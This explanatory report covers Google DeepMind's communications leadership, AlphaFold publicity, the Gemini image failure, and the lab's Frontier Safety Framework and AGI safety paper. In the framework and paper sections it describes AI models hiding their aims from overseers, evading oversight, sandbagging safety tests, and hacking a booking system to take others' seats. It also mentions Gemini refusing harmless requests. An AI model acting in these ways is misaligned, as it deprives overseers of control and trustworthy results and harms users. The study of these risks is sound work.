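# Google DeepMind's communications leadership and how the lab presents AGI safety

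## Google DeepMind and the people who run its communications

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory and the developer of Gemini, the family of models behind the company's chatbot and many of its search features. Its long-term goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. So besides publicising products and scientific results, the lab's communications staff have to explain to governments and the public a technology that does not yet exist and could do great harm.

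### From DeepMind to Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014, which was Google's largest European acquisition at the time, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*. DeepMind became known for deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, and for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AGI was its aim from the start, but this was awkward to admit. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis hesitating in mid-sentence before saying "AGI" at a conference by San Francisco Bay in August 2010.

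On 20 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai merged DeepMind with the Brain team, the deep learning group inside Google Research. Google justified the merger on its blog by saying the combined unit would speed up progress and build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told his staff that he wanted greater speed, simpler decision-making and work done in a "bold and responsible way". Neither Pichai nor Hassabis discussed what would happen if speed and safety conflicted.

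The London lab, known mainly for papers and games, now had products to ship. Hassabis took charge of the merged unit, and Eli Collins joined his leadership team as vice president of product. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher since its early years, led a new scientific board to oversee the direction of research. The Information reported that by September 2025 the lab had about 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier, and had taken in several other Google teams, including the one that makes the Gemini chatbot. In April 2024, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*, the company moved Google Research's responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the colleagues who build the models. It had already moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety group.

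Two further terms recur in the lab's publications about danger. *Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as by asking a model for help in making a pathogen. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, as when it learns to hide its behaviour from the people checking it. Developers can fight misuse by refusing requests and restricting access, but these measures don't help much against a misaligned model. Some harms that people fear from AGI fit neither term. Mass unemployment, for example, could result from systems that work as designed and are used by customers who mean no harm.

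The definition of AGI also varies. A February 2026 TIME profile of a former communications head used the term for a technology that could surpass human geniuses at most tasks, a much higher bar than matching ordinary people. What a spokesperson means by calling AGI "close" therefore depends on which definition they are using.

### The communications heads

The person in that profile is Dex Hunter-Torricke, who joined in 2023 and was head of global communications and marketing. Cambridge ThinkLab, a University of Cambridge group that made him a visiting fellow that autumn, used that title in its welcome notice. His predecessor is hard to identify from public sources. The closest match is Dorothy Chou, a former Google and Uber policy specialist who had also run corporate communications at Dropbox. A 2023 event biography, *Dorothy Chou*, lists her as DeepMind's head of public affairs, which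 is a related but different job. She later became director of public engagement, the title given in SXSW London's *Dorothy Chou*, and leads a group at the lab that imagines what futures with AI could look like.

Hunter-Torricke was a speechwriter and spokesman with no background in AI research when he joined the lab. He started in the office of UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, and in 2011 became Google's first executive speechwriter, writing for Eric Schmidt and Larry Page. He led executive communications at Facebook from 2012 to 2016, according to SOCi's *Dex Hunter-Torricke*. He then ran communications for Elon Musk's SpaceX, and communications and public policy for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. At Google DeepMind, he spent months preparing for the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies discussed the technology's risks.

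Accounts of his exit give two dates a year apart. TIME reported that he decided to leave in October 2024 and told colleagues he would write a book during a year-long noncompete that kept him off the job market. The Connected Life Summit's *Dex Hunter-Torricke*, a biography written for an Oxford conference, says he announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Big Tech. The two dates most likely mark the start and end of one departure. A year from October 2024 ends in October 2025, so he made the announcement at about the time the noncompete lapsed. British employers often keep departing staff on the payroll through such a period, and if Google did so, his employment would have formally ended in October 2025. Neither account gives his last working day.

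In February 2026 he launched a nonprofit, the Center for Tomorrow, and began to criticise the industry's optimism about AI, including his own past work. His first-hand knowledge of the lab's messages probably covers 2023 and most of 2024 but little of what it published after that, which matters when weighing what he has said since.

Amanda Carl Pratt joined before him, in 2022, when the lab was still called DeepMind. She had previously worked at the public relations agency Tierney and then at IBM, where she handled communications for the research division and for the launch of its commercial quantum computing programme. At the lab, she helped build the executive and policy communications teams. By August 2025, according to Axios' *Communicator Spotlight*, she oversaw corporate and strategic communications with a global team of 15. Her staff handled external communications on AGI, responsibility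 and policy, along with executive communications, social media and writing.

Pratt named two priorities to Axios. One was to keep the lab's lead in science, which she tied to AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, and to the Nobel Prize that Hassabis had recently won. The other was to help people understand what AGI means, why it matters, why the lab is pursuing it and how to do so responsibly. She took for granted that the lab would build AGI, as a communications chief almost has to, so the topics she listed did not include whether it should.

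She also criticized her own industry. "What keeps me up at night is a lot of the hype," she said, adding that overselling the technology helps nobody and that her team takes care to understand the risks as well as the benefits. This was a friendly interview in a series for communications professionals, so it is evidence of the team's aims but not of how well it meets them. She also talked about finding "different ways to get eyeballs on your news," including newsletters, podcasts (where executives can show more personality), and the social media accounts of the lab's leaders, through which it releases much of its product news. Seeking attention is compatible with disliking hype, but her team has to manage both at once, often in the same post.

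Pratt's job, as Axios described it, was narrower than that of Hunter-Torricke, whose title included marketing. An undated Google DeepMind job notice, *Director of Internal Communications*, also places internal communications under the head of global communications and marketing. Dot Levin leads part of that internal work, as head of what PR Daily's *Dot Levin* lists as the Internal Communications Strategy Hub. Axios did not call Pratt Hunter-Torricke's successor, and no readily available public source names the person who holds the top post now, which is odd for a public-facing job at a lab of this size.

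### How the work divides

Recruitment notices from 2026 show the structure more clearly than any official description. In April the lab advertised for maternity or paternity cover on a Society, Safety & Responsibility Communications team in London. According to the notice, *Senior Manager, Society, Safety & Responsibility Communications*, the successful candidate would turn technical results, national partnerships and policy positions into narratives that "drive trust in Google DeepMind amongst key opinion formers". The duties include preparing governments for AGI, coaching executives for interviews and official testimony, and handling crises on sensitive policy matters. The preferred qualifications include "a nuanced understanding of the tension between innovation and safety", which the 2023 merger announcements did not mention.

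So the notice shows that the people who write about safety for the public belong to a team with an explicit duty to advance the company's reputation and policy goals, which makes their blog posts corporate communications. That duty is normal for such a team and does not make what they write false. The lab's researchers also publish under their own names, and readers can check a blog post against the paper behind it.

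Google's *Communications Lead, Post AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026), a second notice posted on 19 June, shows how specialised the work has become. It describes a writer and press contact for a team that studies what society might look like once AGI exists. The person hired would work with the Chief AGI Scientist, a title Legg took after the merger, drafting speeches and essays, running executives' social media channels and planning communications "based on public perception". Google asks for seven years of speechwriting and work with senior executives, but only two years of writing about technology. Google's *Communications Manager, DeepMind* (2026), posted six days later, is a more conventional opening for someone used to managing launch calendars and media campaigns.

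Public policy is a separate line of work. Owen Larter is the lab's senior director and head of policy and public affairs, according to his undated Lawfare biography, *Owen Larter*. That makes him the person who deals with legislators and regulators. The safety communications team works with the policy staff, the lawyers, the public engagement group and the safety researchers to keep the lab's public statements in line with its internal priorities.

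The April job notice requires the senior manager to share plans with Google's communications teams around the world, consult them on dealings with the press, and help ensure "a unified voice on global AI policy matters". Media plans have to serve Google's objectives as well as the lab's. The notice gives Google no formal veto, and a job notice cannot show whose objectives take priority when they differ. Google and the lab divided the work of replying to TIME's profile of Hunter-Torricke. A Google DeepMind spokesperson, who declined to be quoted on the record, disputed his main charge and maintained that the lab had always given a balanced account of risks and benefits. A Google spokesperson responded on the Bletchley summit and on whether staff could raise the company's business with Israel.

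### The change of August 2026

Demis Hassabis has been the lab's public face for most of its history. Pratt's remark that people think of AlphaFold and of "Demis" when they think of DeepMind fairly described how the lab had presented itself. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the move as a way to free him for larger questions. Pichai wrote that Hassabis already spent much of his time "engaging externally" and would now put his full attention on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was close.

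Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Fortune (2026) pointed out that he does not have the chief executive title that Hassabis had held. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. On the same day, Google announced that Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, was leaving to start a company. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

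Employees who spoke to Fortune (2026) for an article on 10 August took a less kind view of the change. They saw power shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, after a period of missed deadlines and burnout. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) likewise reported that Google was gathering its AI leadership in one place to compete better, though the company insisted that London remained an important hub. The two readings are compatible, since Hassabis may well have wanted the time and Pichai may well have wanted the lab closer.

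Until August 2026, when Hassabis warned about AGI, he also decided what the lab built and released. He now speaks as chair and as an officer of Alphabet, and he advises Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders but no longer runs their work. His statements may become franker as a result, but they also bind the lab less. Anyone who wants to know whether Google DeepMind will delay a model over a safety concern now has to listen to Kavukcuoglu, who has been a much less public figure, or to Pichai above him.

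A second reorganisation followed within weeks. In late August Google told staff that it would move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of the lab and into global affairs, the part of Google that runs lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the change to early September. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of reporting by Erin Woo in the Wall Street Journal. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in the lab, but managers turned them down. Google replied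 that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them shape safety across all its products.

That may prove right, but it is hard to reconcile with the reason Google gave for moving responsibility staff into the lab in April 2024, which was to have them near the models. The new arrangement also puts people who look for dangers in the models into the same organisation as the people who argue Google's case to governments. In the August memos, neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the communications staff, who presumably now write for a chair in London and a senior vice president in California.

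## AlphaFold, the extinction statement and the Gemini image failure, 2020 to 2024

The lab's reputation, which these communications staff look after, rests largely on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA fairly cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and needs very expensive equipment. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order.

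### AlphaFold and the word "solved"

On 30 November 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold's results in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest that biologists have run every two years since 1994. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have only just worked out and not yet published. Each prediction gets a score from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), John Moult, who co-founded the contest, considered a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory results. Callaway (2020), in *‘It will change everything’*, reported that the program had beaten around 100 other teams.

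The program learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive. Given a new protein, it looks up related proteins from other species, because positions that tend to change together during evolution often touch in the folded shape. It uses such clues to build and refine an estimate of the whole structure, and gives each part a confidence score. It does not simulate the physics of folding, which became one of the main grounds for objecting to DeepMind's claim.

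That claim was in the announcement's title, which called AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". DeepMind credited the verdict to the contest's organisers, justifiably, since Moult told the conference that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem, according to *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*. The announcement also included tributes from eminent scientists, among them the president of the Royal Society and Arthur Levinson, who ran Calico, another Alphabet company, and called AlphaFold "a once in a generation advance". Towards the end, DeepMind listed what it still had to learn, such as how several proteins join into complexes, how they interact with DNA and small molecules, and exactly where every side chain sits.

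Headline writers repeated the claim without the list, as in MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). Harvard Medicine (2024) later collected others, including a description of AlphaFold as "the most important achievement in AI, ever".

Stephen Curry, a structural biologist, objected within days on his blog at Occam's Typewriter (2020). He wrote that only two-thirds of the predictions were comparable to the experimental structures. The average error was 1.6 ångströms, about the width of an atom, and he said drug designers need accuracy of around 0.3 ångströms. He praised the advance but added that "we should not judge science by press releases". Ten days later he retracted a joke comparing AlphaFold to an unreliable satnav and referred his readers to Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist who knew the field better.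 AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold did solve structure prediction, under a definition he carefully set out, but he agreed that it would not design drugs any time soon.

Much of the quarrel was about what "the protein-folding problem" means. DeepMind defined it as working out what shapes proteins fold into. Many biologists also include explaining how a chain reaches its shape, and the opinion article *Protein folds vs. protein folding* takes its title from this distinction. Peter Moore and three colleagues argued in the journal Science in February 2022 that a real solution would derive structures from physics and chemistry. They also thought that even AlphaFold's best predictions were only about as accurate as structures from fairly blurry experimental data.

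In *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*, the crystallographer Helliwell checked that last point on an enzyme he had studied for his doctorate in the 1970s. After routine refinement, the prediction fitted high-resolution X-ray data about as well as a normal model would, and he thought it could have saved him a year's work. He still regarded predictions as hypotheses to test by experiment, and noted that DeepMind sometimes called them accurate structures. Chemistry World's *Predicting protein structure doesn’t necessarily say much about function* pointed out that knowing a protein's correct shape does not establish what the protein does.

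The claim was fair by DeepMind's own definition and for single protein chains. A newspaper reader who concluded that biologists could stop doing experiments was misled, but more by the headlines than by the company, which had at least published its caveats.

### From free database to Nobel Prize

Curry had asked for a peer-reviewed paper and a tool that anyone could use. DeepMind supplied both in July 2021, publishing the method in Nature with its code. It also opened a free database with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which began with hundreds of thousands of predicted structures from 20 species. In July 2022 DeepMind added predictions for nearly every catalogued protein, bringing the total to over 200 million. More than 2 million people had used the database by October 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024).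 Giving the results away was also the best reply to the charge of hype, because any biologist could now test a prediction on a protein they knew, as Helliwell had.

The lab was less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3, which appeared in Nature in May 2024 without its code. Fortune (2024) described it as extending the predictions to how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and other molecules. Researchers could use it only through a website that capped daily predictions and barred commercial work. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest to the journal, arguing that nobody could properly check or build on a method they could not run. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's science research, had said the restriction balanced access against the commercial drug discovery of Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's other company. After these complaints, and within days of publication, the lab promised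 to release the code for academic use within six months. It did so in November 2024, making the trained model available to academics on request, but kept the ban on commercial use.

On 9 October 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and David Baker won the other half for designing new proteins. The committee honoured Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction", a narrower phrase than anything in the 2020 headlines. But it praised the results generously, saying that work which once took years "now takes just a few minutes", according to CBN, a Cypriot news site.

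Three people familiar with the effort told Reuters in 2025 that Hassabis had methodically pursued a Nobel as one of DeepMind's business objectives. He had told staff to look for problems so big that solving them could win one. A Google spokesperson replied that a Nobel had "never been an end in itself" and had come from doing world-class research. Both accounts can be true, because problems chosen with a prize in mind can still be important. But the sources' account suggests that scientific prestige was part of the lab's strategy well before its communications staff had a Nobel to publicise. Jumper left for Anthropic in 2026, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026).

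AlphaFold has also served as an argument for AGI. In the slides for his Nobel lecture in December 2024, Hassabis (2024) described what researchers had done with it, from work on neglected diseases to the structure of the pores in a cell's nucleus. He then turned to "the bigger picture" and proposed that the lab's systems share one method of learning a model of some environment and using it to guide a search through a vast number of possibilities. On this view, AlphaFold is an early product of a general approach, and more general systems should bring more discoveries.

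AlphaFold shows what AI can do for biology, but it doesn't show that the benefits of AGI would be worth the risks, because it is a specialised tool that has no goals outside its task and cannot deceive anyone. Someone worried about AGI could just as fairly cite it as a reason to build more specialised tools instead of AGI.

### Hassabis on extinction and climate change

Hassabis was pairing AlphaFold with warnings about AI well before the prize. Time's January 2023 profile, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, describes him presenting AlphaFold and the lab's nuclear fusion research as the beginning of a grander project, AGI, while calling for care in how companies develop AI.

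On 30 May 2023, less than six weeks after the merger, Hassabis signed the extinction statement, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page lists Hassabis, who has generally preferred to be presented as a scientist, under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures".

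The brief statement did not require signatories to say how likely extinction was, when it might happen or what they would do about it. People who disagreed about all three could therefore sign together, but a signature commits a company to very little. Hassabis explained his own signature in a Guardian interview published on 24 October 2023, saying the signatories had wanted "to give credibility to that being a reasonable thing to discuss".

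The interview came out a week before the Bletchley Park summit and contains his most detailed proposals from this period. He considered the risks of AI as serious as those of climate change. He said the world had been too slow to act together on climate change and must not be as slow with AI. The risks he had in mind included the misuse of AI to help make bioweapons, and super-intelligent systems that threaten human existence. He thought AGI was still a long way off, but that "we can see the path there". He thought existing systems did not pose such risks, but that the next few generations might, once they could plan and remember. He also said that AI could be among the most beneficial technologies ever invented, and asked for a "middle way".

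He proposed building international oversight in stages, each modelled on an existing body. The first would be something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and writes reports for governments. An equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, would come later and do safety research across borders. Perhaps "one day" a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would follow. He conceded that none of these bodies was a direct fit for AI. He also imagined AI models having to pass 1,000 or even 10,000 tests to earn a safety mark like the Kitemark, the British symbol for products that meet a standard.

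A scientific panel can warn and a shared laboratory can do research, but only an inspectorate could have checked what Hassabis's own lab was doing, and he put it last and described it only vaguely. One can defend that order as realistic, since governments agree on reports far more readily than on inspections, and the Intergovernmental Panel itself came before any binding treaty. But it left the lab free to carry on while governments organised themselves. The lab first published limits of its own in May 2024, in the Frontier Safety Framework.

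Hassabis used the same pairing at a more commercial event, the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, on 26 February 2024. According to Mobile World Live, he warned in his keynote that "bad actors" could turn generative AI to harmful ends and said the whole industry had to discuss how to prevent this. He also said progress in protein research could help cut the average time to discover a drug from ten years to "maybe a matter of months". In these talks the benefits usually come with a name and a number, because AlphaFold exists, while the dangers are general and in the future, and dealing with them falls to governments or the whole industry. The dangers are vaguer partly because no AGI disaster has happened, but the contrast leaves audiences with a much clearer picture of the benefits.

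### The Gemini images

Most of the questions for Hassabis that week concerned a much smaller danger, the faults in Google's Gemini chatbot. Google had enabled Gemini to make pictures, including of people, at the beginning of February 2024, and within three weeks users were sharing results that ranged from odd to offensive. When asked for Vikings, popes or Nazi soldiers, Gemini sometimes drew women or people of colour, and in some cases it declined to depict white people at all. Its written answers caused trouble too. *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (Albergotti, 2024) describes one that treated Elon Musk's influence on society as comparable to Adolf Hitler's.

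Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people on 22 February. A spokesman told Platformer that an improved version would follow "soon" (*Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*). The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's senior vice president for search and information products, published an explanation on the company's blog.

Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people because earlier image generators, including OpenAI's, had drawn criticism for showing mostly white people in professional jobs and Black people in stereotyped roles. Showing a range makes sense when someone asks for a picture of football players without giving further details. But according to Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Examples include requests for a German soldier of 1943 and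 for "a white veterinarian with a dog". The model had also become far more cautious than its developers intended, and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

Together, these faults explain how Gemini could both insert diversity where it did not belong and refuse to draw a white person. Raghavan did not explain why nobody at Google had noticed the problem before the launch, although users found it with ordinary requests. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back and warned that Gemini would still make some mistakes.

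Hassabis was gentler in Barcelona three days later. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) quotes him as saying that this was a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly". In Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024), he calls the episode "one of the nuances that comes with advanced AI" and something the whole field is grappling with. His account agrees with Raghavan's on the cause but makes the failure sound like a property of the technology, when Google had chosen the tuning and the launch date.

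Sundar Pichai was the harshest of the three. In a memo to staff on 27 February, which NPR (2024) also reviewed, he wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable". Raghavan's post does not contain the word "bias". Pichai gave no technical causes, but he promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more adversarial testing, which amounts to an admission that the existing procedures had failed. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who was under less pressure to choose his words, told a gathering in San Francisco that "we definitely messed up" and blamed mostly "not thorough testing", according to Fortune (2024).

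Hassabis had hoped to have the feature back within a couple of weeks, but it took six months. In late August 2024, Google began restoring images of people with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying customers who wrote in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions improved evaluations and adversarial testing, and rules out realistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children. Users of the free version in the United States got the feature in February 2025, as Tess Ryan reported.

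### Who answered for the failure

Google's spokesman, Raghavan and Pichai did most of the explaining, and Hassabis also gave an explanation at a conference. This fitted the company's structure, since the team behind the Gemini app did not join the lab until October 2024. But Imagen 2, the model that generated the pictures, came from Google DeepMind. Raghavan's post described the app as a product separate from Google's "underlying AI models" and attributed the fault to the tuning. That account was probably accurate, and it also meant that the apology hardly mentioned the lab, whose name AlphaFold had made valuable.

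Conservatives treated the images as proof of political bias. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described pictures that often played down or ignored white people. The New York Post put the story on its cover, and House Republicans shared the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America". These critics saw the measures that Google called responsible as a way to build its staff's politics into a product used by millions.

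Albergotti, who covered technology for Semafor, thought this was a misreading of the evidence. As far as he could tell, nobody at Google had set out to make the Pope a woman. He thought an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong in the guardrails around the model, and that any company building such products could have made the same kind of error. He saw the failure as a sign of how fast Google was moving under pressure from competitors. That reading is more worrying for anyone interested in AGI, because a company can fix a bad guardrail much more easily than it can stop competing.

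In this dispute, "safety" meant keeping a chatbot from giving offence, which is very different from stopping a system that escapes human control. But both require developers to predict how their tuning will change a model's behaviour and to catch their mistakes before release. Google did neither, even though any user could see the fault at a glance. It would be much harder to catch a model that had learned to help with bioweapons or to hide its aims. To its credit, Google withdrew the feature within days of the outcry and kept it off for months while competitors continued to offer theirs. That April, about seven weeks after Pichai had promised structural changes, Google moved its responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind.

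## Safety frameworks, research papers and late model reports, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for detecting dangerous abilities in its models and deciding how to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies signed safety commitments that included publishing such a policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later counted twelve developers that had one in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

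### How the framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on critical capability levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm in some area, then define the minimum ability it would need to do so. In the first version, a model would reach one level if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. It would reach another if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

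Staff run "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model is approaching a critical level. In 2024 the lab aimed to repeat these tests after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines a model's size, data, algorithms and computing power. A sixfold increase corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Staff had to set each test's pass mark low enough that a model would reach it at least one such interval before the critical level.

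When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff draw up a response plan with two kinds of safeguard. Security measures stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's protections. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and closing abusers' accounts. Under the current version of the framework, a model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

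In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if safeguards were not ready in time, it would "put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to keep unprotected models from reaching a critical level or going on sale. The matching passage in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the lab will accept a risk. An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before outside release, so release is still on hold until it agrees. But for misuse, the lab can continue developing the model and using it internally without those deployment safeguards.

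The governance body may also consider whether a rival's public model has the same ability with weaker protections. This is reasonable for any one company, since withholding a model does little good if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. The lab partly acknowledges this when it writes that its safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones.

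### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

The first version of the framework dealt only with misuse. Even its levels for autonomous models and for models that speed up AI research described what a person might do with them. The lab listed "misaligned AI" under future work. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) said the risks were beyond the reach of existing models and that it aimed to have the framework running by early 2025.

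Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework came out on 4 February 2025, a week before an AI summit in Paris. It recommended a level of security for each critical capability, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had already applied the framework to Gemini 2.0. The lab also addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) called this a theoretical problem. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists deceptive alignment and misuse as the two risks the framework covers.

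In version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models able to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It also widened its treatment of misalignment, but it described the misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk, so a model could have reached one without triggering any stated rule about its release.

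That changed on 17 April 2026 with version 3.1, which introduced tracked capability levels for harm that is "significant" but short of "severe". One of them covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the lab "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The lab must then periodically assess the risk, including from high-risk uses inside Google, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. Misalignment was among the last dangers in the framework to get a working procedure, almost three years after Hassabis signed the extinction statement.

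*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed the new levels and the stronger protection against insider threats. The reviewer thought the stealth level was vague and wanted to know which tests would be used to assess it. The framework's new governance section is one paragraph long and doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Outside experts take part "as needed", with no stated role.

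The reviewer also noticed that this was the only version without a press release. The lab instead added a few paragraphs to its September 2025 announcement. So the version with its most concrete step yet on misalignment got the least publicity, which is odd for a lab that wants people to know how seriously it takes AGI.

### One level, from definition to test result

A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when the lab or others have used it to accelerate AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". This matters for AGI because faster research could bring other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. The lab recommends stricter security for such a model than for one that reaches any misuse level. A higher level covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the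 same cost.

The 2024 definition instead covered a model that *could* significantly accelerate research if widely deployed, and gave a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. The new wording gives no figure, and a model reaches the level only once the acceleration has happened. The lab can fairly argue that it can observe its own research speeding up more reliably than it can predict this from a test. But outsiders cannot see the lab's internal records, and "substantially" gives them no specific amount to check. All of the advance warning has to come from the alert threshold, which should be reached earlier.

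The lab applied this level in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, which runs to more than 90 pages. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which, if right, puts Argon below the level. It also found that some parts of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". Together, these findings describe a lab that is moving towards the level but has not reached it.

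The report also has a separate assessment of the new stealth level, and its chapter on chemical and biological weapons covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. The framework depends on the answer, because an early warning test is no use if the model can fail it on purpose.

### The AGI safety paper of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan, Alexander Matt Turner and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper that is the lab's fullest public account of the danger from AGI. They set out to address harms "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and sorted the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In a mistake, the system does harm without realising it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at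 fault.

Shah and colleagues treated only misuse and misalignment in depth. They expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to greatly reduce the risk from mistakes. They thought structural risks called for new norms and institutions more than for technical work at one lab. This focus is sensible for a technical paper, but it leaves out much of what worries the public, including mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

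"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" assumed that AI would keep improving through broadly current methods, that it would not stop at human ability, and that progress would come without sudden large jumps. Much of the plan depends on the last assumption, because gradual progress lets developers test a defence on one generation of models before they need it for the next. The paper described timelines as highly uncertain but called it "plausible" that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. It set a high threshold, a system matching the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

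"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes the same defences against misuse as the Frontier Safety Framework, and two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that shares its developers' aims, using "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work too complex to check unaided. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a person decides between them. The second line assumes that the first has failed, so developers treat the model as a possibly hostile insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. The paper presents this as a research plan and acknowledges that many problems remain unsolved.

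The paper names existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm. The authors added that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide what counts as severe in less clear cases. In the accompanying blog post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Anca Dragan, Shah and two colleagues began with what AGI could do for drug discovery, economic growth and climate change. They illustrated misalignment with an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the booking system to take seats that other people already have. The example is accurate and easy to follow, but it is about the mildest one available, and someone who read only the post would get little sense of how severe the authors thought the harm could be.

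Press headlines were more alarming than the post. Ars Technica wrote that DeepMind had detailed "all the ways AGI could wreck the world", and NDTV wrote that Google had predicted human-like AI by 2030 that might destroy mankind. The paper predicted neither the date nor the destruction. The post explains what AGI is and why the lab wants it, which is the job that Pratt described to Axios a few months later. But to judge the scale of the danger, the public had only the post's cinema-ticket example and headlines about the end of the world.

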